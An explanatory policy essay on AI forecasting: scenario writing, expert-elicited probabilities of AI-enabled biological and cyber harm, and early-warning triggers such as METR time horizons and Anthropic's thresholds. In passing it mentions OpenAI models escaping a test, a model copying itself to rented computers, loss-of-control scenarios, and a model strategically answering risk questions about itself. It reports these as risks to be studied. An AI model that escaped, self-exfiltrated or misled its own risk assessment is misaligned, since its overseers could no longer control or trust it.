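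Other forecasters also read *AI 2027*. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels consulted the *AI 2027* team while writing its five scenarios for Europe, and Sarma and colleagues thank Kokotajlo for comments on their RAND report. Such consultation is normal in a small field, but it means that when a minister finds the same future in three documents, all three may reflect a single opinion.

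The employees' letter came out within weeks of *AI 2040* and asked the American government to support an international effort, which *AI 2040* also recommends. The timing suggests that *AI 2040* may have influenced the letter, but employees of AI companies had many other reasons to worry that summer, including the escape of OpenAI's models from a test. The AI Futures Project certainly responded to the letter, since it wrote its domestic proposals the following week.

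Kokotajlo's group wants to be both accurate and persuasive. In an interview with Jasmine Sun about scenarios as a tool for truth-seeking and advocacy, he said he hoped many other people would write them. The two aims conflict when people judge the forecasts. If the November forecast helps persuade companies to slow down, superhuman AI researchers may not arrive in 2027, and critics will say the forecasters were wrong again. Lifland and colleagues guarded against this by making the forecast conditional on no "substantial deliberate slowdown". Their forecast would be easier to judge if they said now how much slowing would count as substantial. A cap that delays progress by a year presumably would count, but by their own estimate Anthropic's six weeks would not.

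## Expert probabilities in models of biological and cyber risk

The AI Futures Project's models estimate when AI will reach a given level of capability, but not how much harm will follow, which a government deciding on safeguards also needs to know. Some researchers therefore divide a harm into steps, ask experts how likely each step is, and calculate the overall risk. The approach comes from nuclear engineering. The Reactor Safety Study, which the American nuclear regulator published in 1975, estimated the chance of a catastrophic accident from the chances of many smaller failures. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor's parts fail, and they have records of how often pumps and valves do. Nobody has comparable records of attacks that use a newly released AI system, so researchers have to rely much more on experts' judgements.

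### A three-step example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals try to extort money from companies 1,000 times a year. They have to get into a company's network, reach its important files and make it pay. Experts estimate the chance of each step, assuming that the one before it succeeded:

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Reaching the files | 30% | 50% | 70% |
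| Forcing payment | 20% | 40% | 60% |

With the middle values, an attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04, so 40 attacks a year succeed. If each costs the victim £1 million, the expected loss is £40 million a year.

A Monte Carlo simulation shows how uncertain that figure is. As in the AI 2027 timeline model, a computer draws values from the ranges thousands of times, producing a distribution, here of expected losses. A simpler version can be done by hand. Suppose each step's true probability is equally likely to be the low figure or the high one, which gives eight combinations. The expected loss is £6 million if all three figures are low and £126 million if all three are high. If the errors are independent, each of these extremes has a 1 in 8 chance, and the average over all eight combinations is still £40 million.

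The errors are probably not independent, because someone who underestimates how much AI helps with the first step is likely to underestimate its help with the others. In the extreme case, the three figures are either all low or all high, and the loss is either £6 million or £126 million with equal probability. The expected loss then rises by 65 percent to £66 million, and the worst outcome becomes four times as likely, even though the estimates for the individual steps have not changed.

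*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, reports that most current models of AI risk assume that their factors are independent. One reason is the number of relationships to estimate, since five factors form 10 pairs and ten form 45. An expert who can barely estimate the probability of one step will also struggle to say how an error in that estimate relates to errors in others.

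### Better estimates from the experts

Organisers often collect the ranges with the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Each expert investigates the question alone and makes a private estimate. The experts then discuss their answers and reasons, usually with a facilitator, and each makes a second private estimate. The organisers aggregate the second estimates. Unlike panellists in a traditional Delphi study, the experts talk to one another directly, but they don't have to agree.

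Under the protocol, each expert gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the first two. People who have to give a 90 percent range tend to make it too narrow, and letting them state their own confidence reduces this error. The organisers can then convert all the ranges to the same confidence level. If an expert's best guess is 20 percent and she is 50 percent confident in a range of 10 to 30, a simple rule for converting this to an 80 percent range multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/50, which gives 4 to 36.

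Organisers also have to decide how much weight to give each expert. The simplest option is to weight them equally. The main alternative, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, begins with test questions whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. Experts get more weight if the ranges they give are well calibrated and narrow enough to be useful. Suppose one expert puts the probability of a step at 10 percent and another puts it at 40. Equal weights give 25 percent. If the first expert did much better on the test and gets nine tenths of the weight, the result is 13 percent.

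Nuclear engineers and volcanologists have used this method. It is harder to apply to AI, because the test questions should resemble the real ones, and few questions about how much AI helps an attacker have known answers.

### The forecasts of biological risk

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked for the final probability directly, without dividing it into steps. In the winter of 2024–25 they surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). The question was how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert's answers were:

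| Condition | Probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round their restrictions. Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about nine tenths of the added risk.

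The second condition produced a slightly lower figure than the first, which is strange because amateurs who can actually make a virus would seem to be a more direct danger than a model that does well on a test. Some experts may have taken a high test score as a sign that AI would be good at many other things, in which case the rise to 1.5 percent is not the effect of that one ability. The difference between the two conditions is also small enough to be noise. Only about 3 percent of the experts invited completed the survey, which took several hours, and those most worried about the subject may have been the most willing to take the time.

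Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025, a few months after the survey. Taken literally, the experts' answers now implied a risk of 1.5 percent.

A later panel gave a lower figure. In the second half of 2025, FRI asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists a very similar question about 2028, and the median answer was again 0.3 percent. The panels and the wording differed, so the results do not directly contradict each other. But they suggest that people expect AI passing a test to have a larger effect when they imagine it than after it has happened.

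Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modelled the risk from only individuals and very small groups, using six factors: how many people have various levels of training, what share could do the laboratory work, how often something would stop them, how many would try, how often an attempt would start an epidemic, and how many people would die. He estimated a 0.15 percent annual chance of such an epidemic. If AI greatly improved both the laboratory skills and the planning of people with a science degree, and nobody added safeguards, his estimate rose to about 1 percent, with a 90 percent range from 0.15 to 13 percent.

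Part of that increase comes from Righetti's assumption that twice as many people without specialist training would try if AI made success more likely. Most models leave out this kind of link between factors, which is also one of the hardest to check, but he warns that ignoring it could lead to a large underestimate.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures, with medians of 0.1 percent before and 0.6 percent after. These figures support the model less than they appear to, because the reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's estimates and reasoning. The five superforecasters also came from the FRI study, which Righetti co-authored.

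### The trial with 153 novices

Both exercises relied on guesses about how much AI would help a beginner in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (Righetti was a senior author of this study too.) In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone for eight weeks, using a harmless virus for tasks that resembled the stages of making one.

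Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference is not statistically significant. People with AI had a somewhat higher success rate at growing cells (69 percent against 55 percent), and they tended to get further through the tasks even when they didn't finish. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

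So few participants succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect on its main outcome. The team had planned for success rates of 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the lower rates it observed, a true doubling of the odds of success would have produced a statistically significant result only about 36 percent of the time.

The trial does not refute the 1.5 percent forecast. The forecast is about whether anyone in the world causes an epidemic in a given year, which depends on how many people want to, whether the authorities stop them and whether the disease spreads. The trial measured one ability in one group of people. It supplied the equipment and materials, which made the work easier than it would be for an attacker, but it allowed only eight weeks and recruited mostly undergraduates, while an attacker might have a doctorate or years to work. Hong and colleagues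 say the results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, partly because models keep improving.

The trial bears on the assumption that an AI model's skill on a written test passes to the person using it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that people with limited training could perform at or above expert level with AI when the tasks were on a computer. In the laboratory, participants had to recognise wrong answers and do the work by hand. AI had met one of FRI's two conditions, the one about the test, by April 2025, but that summer it was still far from meeting the other, about half of non-experts.

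Before the results came out, FRI's later panel had also forecast the trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these medians for the share of people who would complete the core tasks:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

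Forecasters have usually underestimated how well AI will do on tests, but here they overestimated how much it would help people. Adjusting their forecasts on the assumption that AI always arrives sooner than experts think would have made this overestimate worse.

The virologists, who knew most about the work, did worst, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but it shows why Cooke's test questions might be useful. Parry and colleagues in effect had a dozen such questions in those they asked about the trial. The 15 forecasters who did best on them had put the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 at a median of 0.18 percent, against 0.3 percent for the whole panel. Giving these forecasters more weight would have lowered the estimate, but only slightly compared with the disagreement within the panel.

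Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, which is a sensible change in response to a single trial that tested only one step.

### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed step-by-step models so far. Most of the core team worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how to measure and manage AI risk. The team combined types of attacker, target and method, discarded unrealistic and repetitive combinations, and kept nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.

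Each scenario has four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The team used a public catalogue of attackers' tactics to split the chance of success into steps. They drew on past incidents and industry data to set baseline values for a world without useful AI, and an expert reviewed each scenario's baseline.

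To link what AI can do to what attackers achieve, they then used two benchmarks: Cybench, which consists of security puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to estimate each factor if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a given point in the ranking.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. They followed the IDEA protocol in a two-round Delphi, and superforecasters led an online discussion between the rounds. Covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty would have required 50 best guesses from each expert, each with a range and a reason, so the researchers skipped steps that already succeeded at least 85 percent of the time.

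The experts agreed fairly well about probabilities but much less about quantities such as the number of attackers, especially for more capable AI. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

The team joined the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which factors depend on which. The benchmark score is at the top and affects the factors below it. Suppose a step succeeds 20 percent of the time if AI can solve only the easier tasks and 50 percent of the time if it can also solve the hard ones. An analyst who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI can solve the hard ones would put the step's chance of success at 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 29 percent. When a new model's score shows whether AI can solve the hard tasks, she updates that one probability and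 the computer recalculates the rest.

For each random draw, the computer picks one of the nine experts with equal probability and takes every factor from that person. If an expert tends to give high or low figures throughout, this preserves that pattern, which can change the result. In the three-step example, if one expert had given all the low figures and another all the high ones, averaging each step before multiplying would have put the chance of success at 4 percent. Multiplying each expert's figures before averaging would have put it at 6.6 percent. The method cannot correct an error that all nine experts share.

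### Language models in place of experts

The other eight scenarios needed thousands more estimates, so Murray and colleagues got them from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the language model descriptions of five imaginary security experts and asked it to answer as each one. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

In the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, the gap in the final estimate of added risk was much larger, and the humans' figure could be more than ten times the model's. The model also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, which makes no sense when that AI can do everything the less capable one can.

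In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased expected harm. Expected harm fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The model's output attributed this to unreliable AI tools hindering skilled attackers, which is possible, but part of the fall comes from how its estimates represented uncertainty. Suppose an attack usually costs £1 million but has a one in ten chance of costing £20 million, for an average of £2.9 million. If the model, standing in for an expert, gives a narrow range around £1 million, the estimated average drops by nearly two thirds even though the attack is the same.

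The five simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. Their agreement is weak evidence that they were right, because all five were the same model with different instructions. A second round of estimates made little difference.

Jackson and colleagues raise a deeper problem, which is that developers might decide whether to release a language model using risk estimates from a similar model. If such models share a blind spot about what they can do, it will appear in both the system and the assessment. A more capable model might even recognise what the questions are for and answer strategically. Stand-ins still seem useful for a first draft, which can show human experts which of several thousand numbers deserve their time. They are much less suitable for estimating the quantities, where they differed most from people and the human experts were least certain.

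### Who uses the numbers

No developer, regulator or standard-setter appears to have based a threshold on probabilities of harm elicited from experts. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most advanced models should model and estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues note that the term is undefined in the code and that experts disagree on which methods qualify. Developers' own thresholds are mostly verbal descriptions of capabilities, such as "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon.

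California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage) but does not give a probability. Two companies could therefore agree on how bad an accident would be but disagree on whether the law covers it.

Britain does use a numerical cut-off for likelihood. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the country's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. FRI's 0.3 percent is 300 times that minimum, so the risk would stay above it even if the estimate were far too high. The two-year limit would have excluded the risk, though, because the experts were making forecasts for 2028 in early 2025.

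Righetti illustrates how such an estimate could be used as a threshold. In his scenario, AI adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. At the $8.75 million that an American agency assigns to a life, this is about $100 billion, which he says meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. By the same method, the reviewers' medians imply about 6,000 additional deaths and $53 billion, which would not meet it. The comparison is loose because the definition concerns how bad an event would be, while the estimates are yearly averages over events that will probably not happen.

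### False precision

Critics of these models can point to that example, in which a careful author and careful reviewers produced estimates on opposite sides of the line, though each estimate was well within the other's range. A regulator who had seen only one of the figures might have thought the matter settled. More detail doesn't necessarily help. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that finely divided models give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. Nobody can check the total against experience either, as insurers check their models against past floods, because the catastrophes have not happened.

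Mengesha and colleagues propose listing varied crises, without estimating their likelihoods, and asking which government capabilities, such as the power to shut down a data centre, would help in many of them. This avoids arguments over precise probabilities, but governments cannot afford every capability. Choosing among them involves an unstated judgement of likelihood or severity, as the British health department's choice of scenarios did.

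Murray and colleagues make a similar reply about qualitative ratings, which rest on the same guesses but hide them. When FRI asked its later panel about a major outbreak, a quarter of forecasters said 0.005 percent or less and a quarter said 1 percent or more. All of them might have called the risk "low". With numbers, the two groups can see that their estimates differ by a factor of 200 or more and look for the step that accounts for the difference. If they disagree about what beginners can do in a laboratory, researchers can run a trial.

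This is a good defence of asking for numbers, but not of every use of them. The estimates are safer for comparing safeguards than for judging the total risk. FRI's median expert thought that safeguards would cut the risk from 1.25 to 0.4 percent, a fall of about two thirds. If both figures are ten times too high, the fall is still two thirds, and the safeguards are still better than one that cuts the risk by a tenth. But the number of lives saved depends on the total risk. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the safeguards would prevent 850 expected deaths a year on the experts' figures, but only 85 if those figures are ten times too high. A government could reasonably use such estimates now to choose between safeguards of similar cost. To decide whether a model is safe enough to release, it would also need to look at the top of the range as well as the median, and remember that the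 risk model covers only the scenarios people thought to include.

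## Early warning signs and triggers for changing policy

A government can agree in advance what it will do if a particular sign appears, rather than settle on a probability or a date. Engineers do the same when they close a flood barrier once the river reaches a marked height. Such an agreement needs an observable sign, an action, and somebody responsible for taking it. AI researchers have put most of their effort into the sign.

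### How to choose a canary

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) looks for milestones in AI research that give people time to prepare for what those milestones make possible. The title refers to the canaries that coal miners took underground because the birds collapsed from bad air before the miners did.

Experts first identify milestones in AI progress. Organisers should ask them only about what they know, so a machine-learning researcher describes the limits of the methods she uses, and a psychologist describes human abilities that machines lack. Overcoming each limitation is a milestone. The group then draws a causal graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress on B. The canaries, or early warning signs, are milestones that have many outgoing arrows or lie on the only route to an important development.

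One of the chapter's two illustrations concerns AI that matches an average adult on the main abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. It starts from Cremer's interviews with 25 experts in computer science, neuroscience and other fields. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves, as a demonstration. Part of their map looks like this:

| Milestone | What it directly enables |
|---|---|
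| Variable binding | Grammar, mathematical reasoning, forming concepts, flexible memory |
| Flexible memory | Learning from changing data, learning continually, revising old interpretations |
| Forming concepts | Reasoning about things that cannot be seen, such as intentions |
| Reasoning about things that cannot be seen | Understanding causes |

Variable binding means keeping the parts of a situation separate from their roles, so that "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same parts in different roles. It is the clearest canary because its four outgoing arrows lead, directly or through other abilities, to all nine other abilities in the table. Flexible memory has three arrows and also qualifies. Reasoning about unseen things has only one arrow here, but it is the only route shown to understanding causes, and Cremer and Whittlestone also chose it as a canary. They let the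 experts decide how many arrows a canary needs, and suggest setting the number low because a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed warning.

Variable binding would have been hard to use as a canary. Language models have since become very good at grammar and mathematics, but researchers have never agreed on whether or when they acquired variable binding. An official watching for it would have noticed those later milestones first.

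In the other illustration, about manipulating voters, the suggested canary is how well software detects the mood of a text, which could help bots keep people talking. This canary is easier to test, but large language models improved at many language tasks together, leaving little time between milestones. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that their method assumes a delay between them. They also warn that a good map of milestones could speed up AI research by showing people what to work on.

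They want a canary to trigger public deliberation as well as official monitoring. Citizens could then discuss a specific development while they could still influence it. This would also partly answer a question Brundage left open, namely when the public should join in.

### RAND's two triggers

In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues recommend basing different policies on different evidence. Job programmes can respond to job losses as they appear, but safety measures should respond to what AI can do, which is a sign closer to the danger. The report also recommends conditional questions, such as how a forecast would change under a different investment or diplomatic policy. It compares AGI forecasts to military planning for a war over Taiwan, since officials prepare for that war without agreeing on how likely it is.

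The report gives two examples of triggers: AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revise any scenario in which AGI is still far off. Revising a scenario doesn't protect anyone by itself, so a government that adopted these triggers would also need to decide who declares them met and what happens next.

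### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizons, explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, are the obvious way to check the software trigger. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent tries each task six times, and reviewers look for cheating. METR then fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve crosses 50 percent. It measures difficulty, and the agent usually finishes several times faster than a person.

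Suppose an agent's odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. If it succeeds on 80 percent of four-hour tasks (odds of 4 to 1), it succeeds on 67 percent of eight-hour tasks (2 to 1) and 50 percent of 16-hour tasks (1 to 1). Its time horizon is 16 hours, but it still completes a third of 32-hour tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. Twenty-seven hours is a little over three working days, so the trigger of several weeks seems some way off.

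But RAND's wording doesn't specify a success rate. On the same invented curve, a model with a 27-hour horizon would already complete about a quarter of projects that take two working weeks, or 80 hours. If the trend continued, models would complete half of them by May 2027 and four fifths by December 2027. Two officials who assumed different success rates could therefore disagree by a year about when the trigger was met.

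### When the measure wears out

In May 2026 METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had. In January, METR (2026) had expanded the set to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that none took more than 30 hours and that reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent. The November measurements use longer tasks, but these are expensive to make. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work, and at the current pace models soon exceed what those tasks can measure.

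The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is a little over four months of progress. An error of that size would matter a lot for a policy trigger set at a particular horizon, though little for a ten-year plan.

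Extrapolating the trend in AI time horizons is also risky. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Difficulty rose steadily among the longer tasks in his data, which gives some support for measuring progress in doublings over that range. Nobody knows whether this holds for tasks that take several weeks.

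Real projects are also messier than test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months, and Naam argues that the gap is growing. He criticises the extrapolations more than METR's own measurements, and METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work. A government would still need to decide whether its trigger refers to test tasks or real projects.

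Some research skills cannot be measured this way. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such a test depends on the judges' opinions, so a developer could dispute the result more easily than it could dispute a failed piece of code.

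RAND's other trigger is even harder to check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But programming is only part of research. Suppose programming takes 30 days of a 100-day research project, and AI makes it eight times as fast. The project then takes 74 days, so research is about 1.4 times as fast. One person could report that AI had automated a quarter of the work on this project, and another that it had automated nearly all the programming.

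Outsiders also depend on what companies let them publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could publish its broad conclusions, but readers cannot check how it reached them.

A trigger should therefore include a rule for what happens when the test no longer works. A regulator could treat the trigger as met once models solve nearly every task and nobody has a harder test, which would give developers a reason to pay for better ones. It could also follow RAND's advice to combine several imperfect indicators. If each of three indicators catches a real change 70 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time, acting when any two agree catches 78 percent of changes and cuts false alarms to 3 percent. This works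 only if the indicators' errors are independent, and they would not be if all three were built on METR's tasks.

### What a state would need in a crisis

A trigger is of little use to a government that cannot act on it, so Mengesha and colleagues start by asking how a government would respond. They ask who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers tomorrow, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency order a shutdown. Officials can answer these questions without knowing how likely the event is.

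Preparing for one expected crisis can fail even when the expectation is nearly right. An influenza pandemic was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners didn't anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid-19.

The team collected 28 scenarios in four groups: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They varied features such as whether the harm was intended, so that the scenarios would not all be alike. They then listed 65 government capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each scenario, raters judge whether each capability applies, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rate how much it would help and what harm it might do to others.

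So far the team has rated only 13 of the 65, mostly by its own judgement. It thought governments could improvise only one of these. Putting institutions on a crisis footing and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules it tried. If the full exercise confirmed this, ministers could start on both without first agreeing how cautious to be. One cheap step would be to name a lead agency for each kind of crisis.

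Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If each independently had a 90 percent chance of being ready, the chance that all 12 were ready would be only 28 percent. A government that was fairly well prepared in every area could therefore still be unable to respond.

The method does not include triggers, by design. It identifies what a government should have ready, but not when to pay for the expensive parts, so it works best alongside an early warning system.

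### Whether AI now has its own IPCC

In 2019 Brundage found no close equivalent of the IPCC for AI. Two international bodies now do part of what the IPCC does for climate change. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the 2023 summit in Britain. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about a hundred experts contribute. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, with two short updates in autumn 2025 because the field was moving too fast for an annual report.

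The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations published on 1 July 2026, covers a wider range of subjects, including economics, human rights, culture and child safety. Its main warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It also warns policymakers that conclusive evidence may arrive too late to be useful, which is almost exactly Collingridge's dilemma. The panel briefed a global meeting of governments in Geneva in July, and its next annual report is due in time for the next such meeting, in New York in May 2027.

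These two bodies provide much of the synthesis that was missing. Governments that cannot afford their own experts now have a shared account of the evidence, which matters most for countries with no AI companies. But neither body can set binding thresholds for developers or require governments to respond. Both also rely on other organisations' measurements. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls METR's chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, so a flaw in this small organisation's test tasks could affect what many governments believe.

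The larger problem is how fast AI is improving. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete grows about tenfold in a year. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and they want continuously tracked indicators. The UN panel's planned short briefs on fast-moving issues would help. AI still has no public equivalent of the official figures that energy analysts can get every week.

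### Triggers that developers and governments have reached

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is a fairly clear example of a trigger working. The company could not rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Its safety policy required filters for dangerous requests and stronger protection for the model's weights in that case, even without proof that the model was dangerous. Anthropic released the model with both safeguards in place.

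The threshold Anthropic reached in November 2026 concerned AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and AI must plausibly be the cause. METR also estimated about a twofold increase, but with enough uncertainty that the true figure could be well below the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that assessment, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold.

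On 9 November, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company as a whole had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's research. Relying on expectations allowed Anthropic to avoid waiting for a measurement that might have come too late, but it also made the decision depend more on the company's own judgement.

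Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, about six weeks earlier, the company had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5. A lower trigger set at that level would have given more notice, so preparations could have started before the main trigger was reached.

Three weeks after the determination, Anthropic announced its 14-day wait before using new models for AI research. The timing suggests a connection, but Amodei called the wait only a first small step towards a speed limit. The wait is a weaker response than one the company had fixed in advance and could not easily reduce.

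Governments have acted too, though it is harder to tell whether they were following a rule. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government wanted time to assess it. Officials had already restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over their hacking abilities. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced models but didn't publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). Keeping the framework secret may stop companies from training models to stay just under a limit, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials apply the same limit to every company.

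### Moving a trigger when it becomes costly

An obvious objection to triggers is that whoever sets one can change it just before it becomes burdensome. Shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the release would bring into force, so that it no longer covered some employees with access to systems handling the weights. It went further in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its policy, which Mengesha and colleagues report made any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by rivals.

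That condition makes sense in a Stag Hunt, where a developer that holds back alone ends up worse off. But if every developer adopts it, each will wait for the others and nobody will slow down. Mengesha and colleagues add that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm when a company crosses one.

Some changes are justified, because tests become less useful over time and researchers learn that an early sign was a poor one. A ban on revisions would leave companies following rules they knew to be wrong, so it would be better to make suspicious changes harder. A looser threshold could apply only to models whose training has not yet begun, and the company could publish the result under both the old and new thresholds. An outside body could decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's November statement was subject to a little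 of this discipline, since a company that misleads investors in a share prospectus can be sued.

A company can also keep a trigger but reduce the response it sets off. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) likens the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in fog near a precipice. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China. The 14-day wait is tiny compared with that, though a developer acting alone has reason to fear that a longer wait would hand the lead to a rival.

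Amodei's proposal to legally require a wait of 60 to 90 days would help with that fear, because it would bind his rivals too. Legislators can also move a deadline, as the EU did when it postponed its rules for high-risk AI. But the EU had to do so in public, with reasons that opponents could contest, whereas a company can rewrite its own policy whenever its leaders agree.
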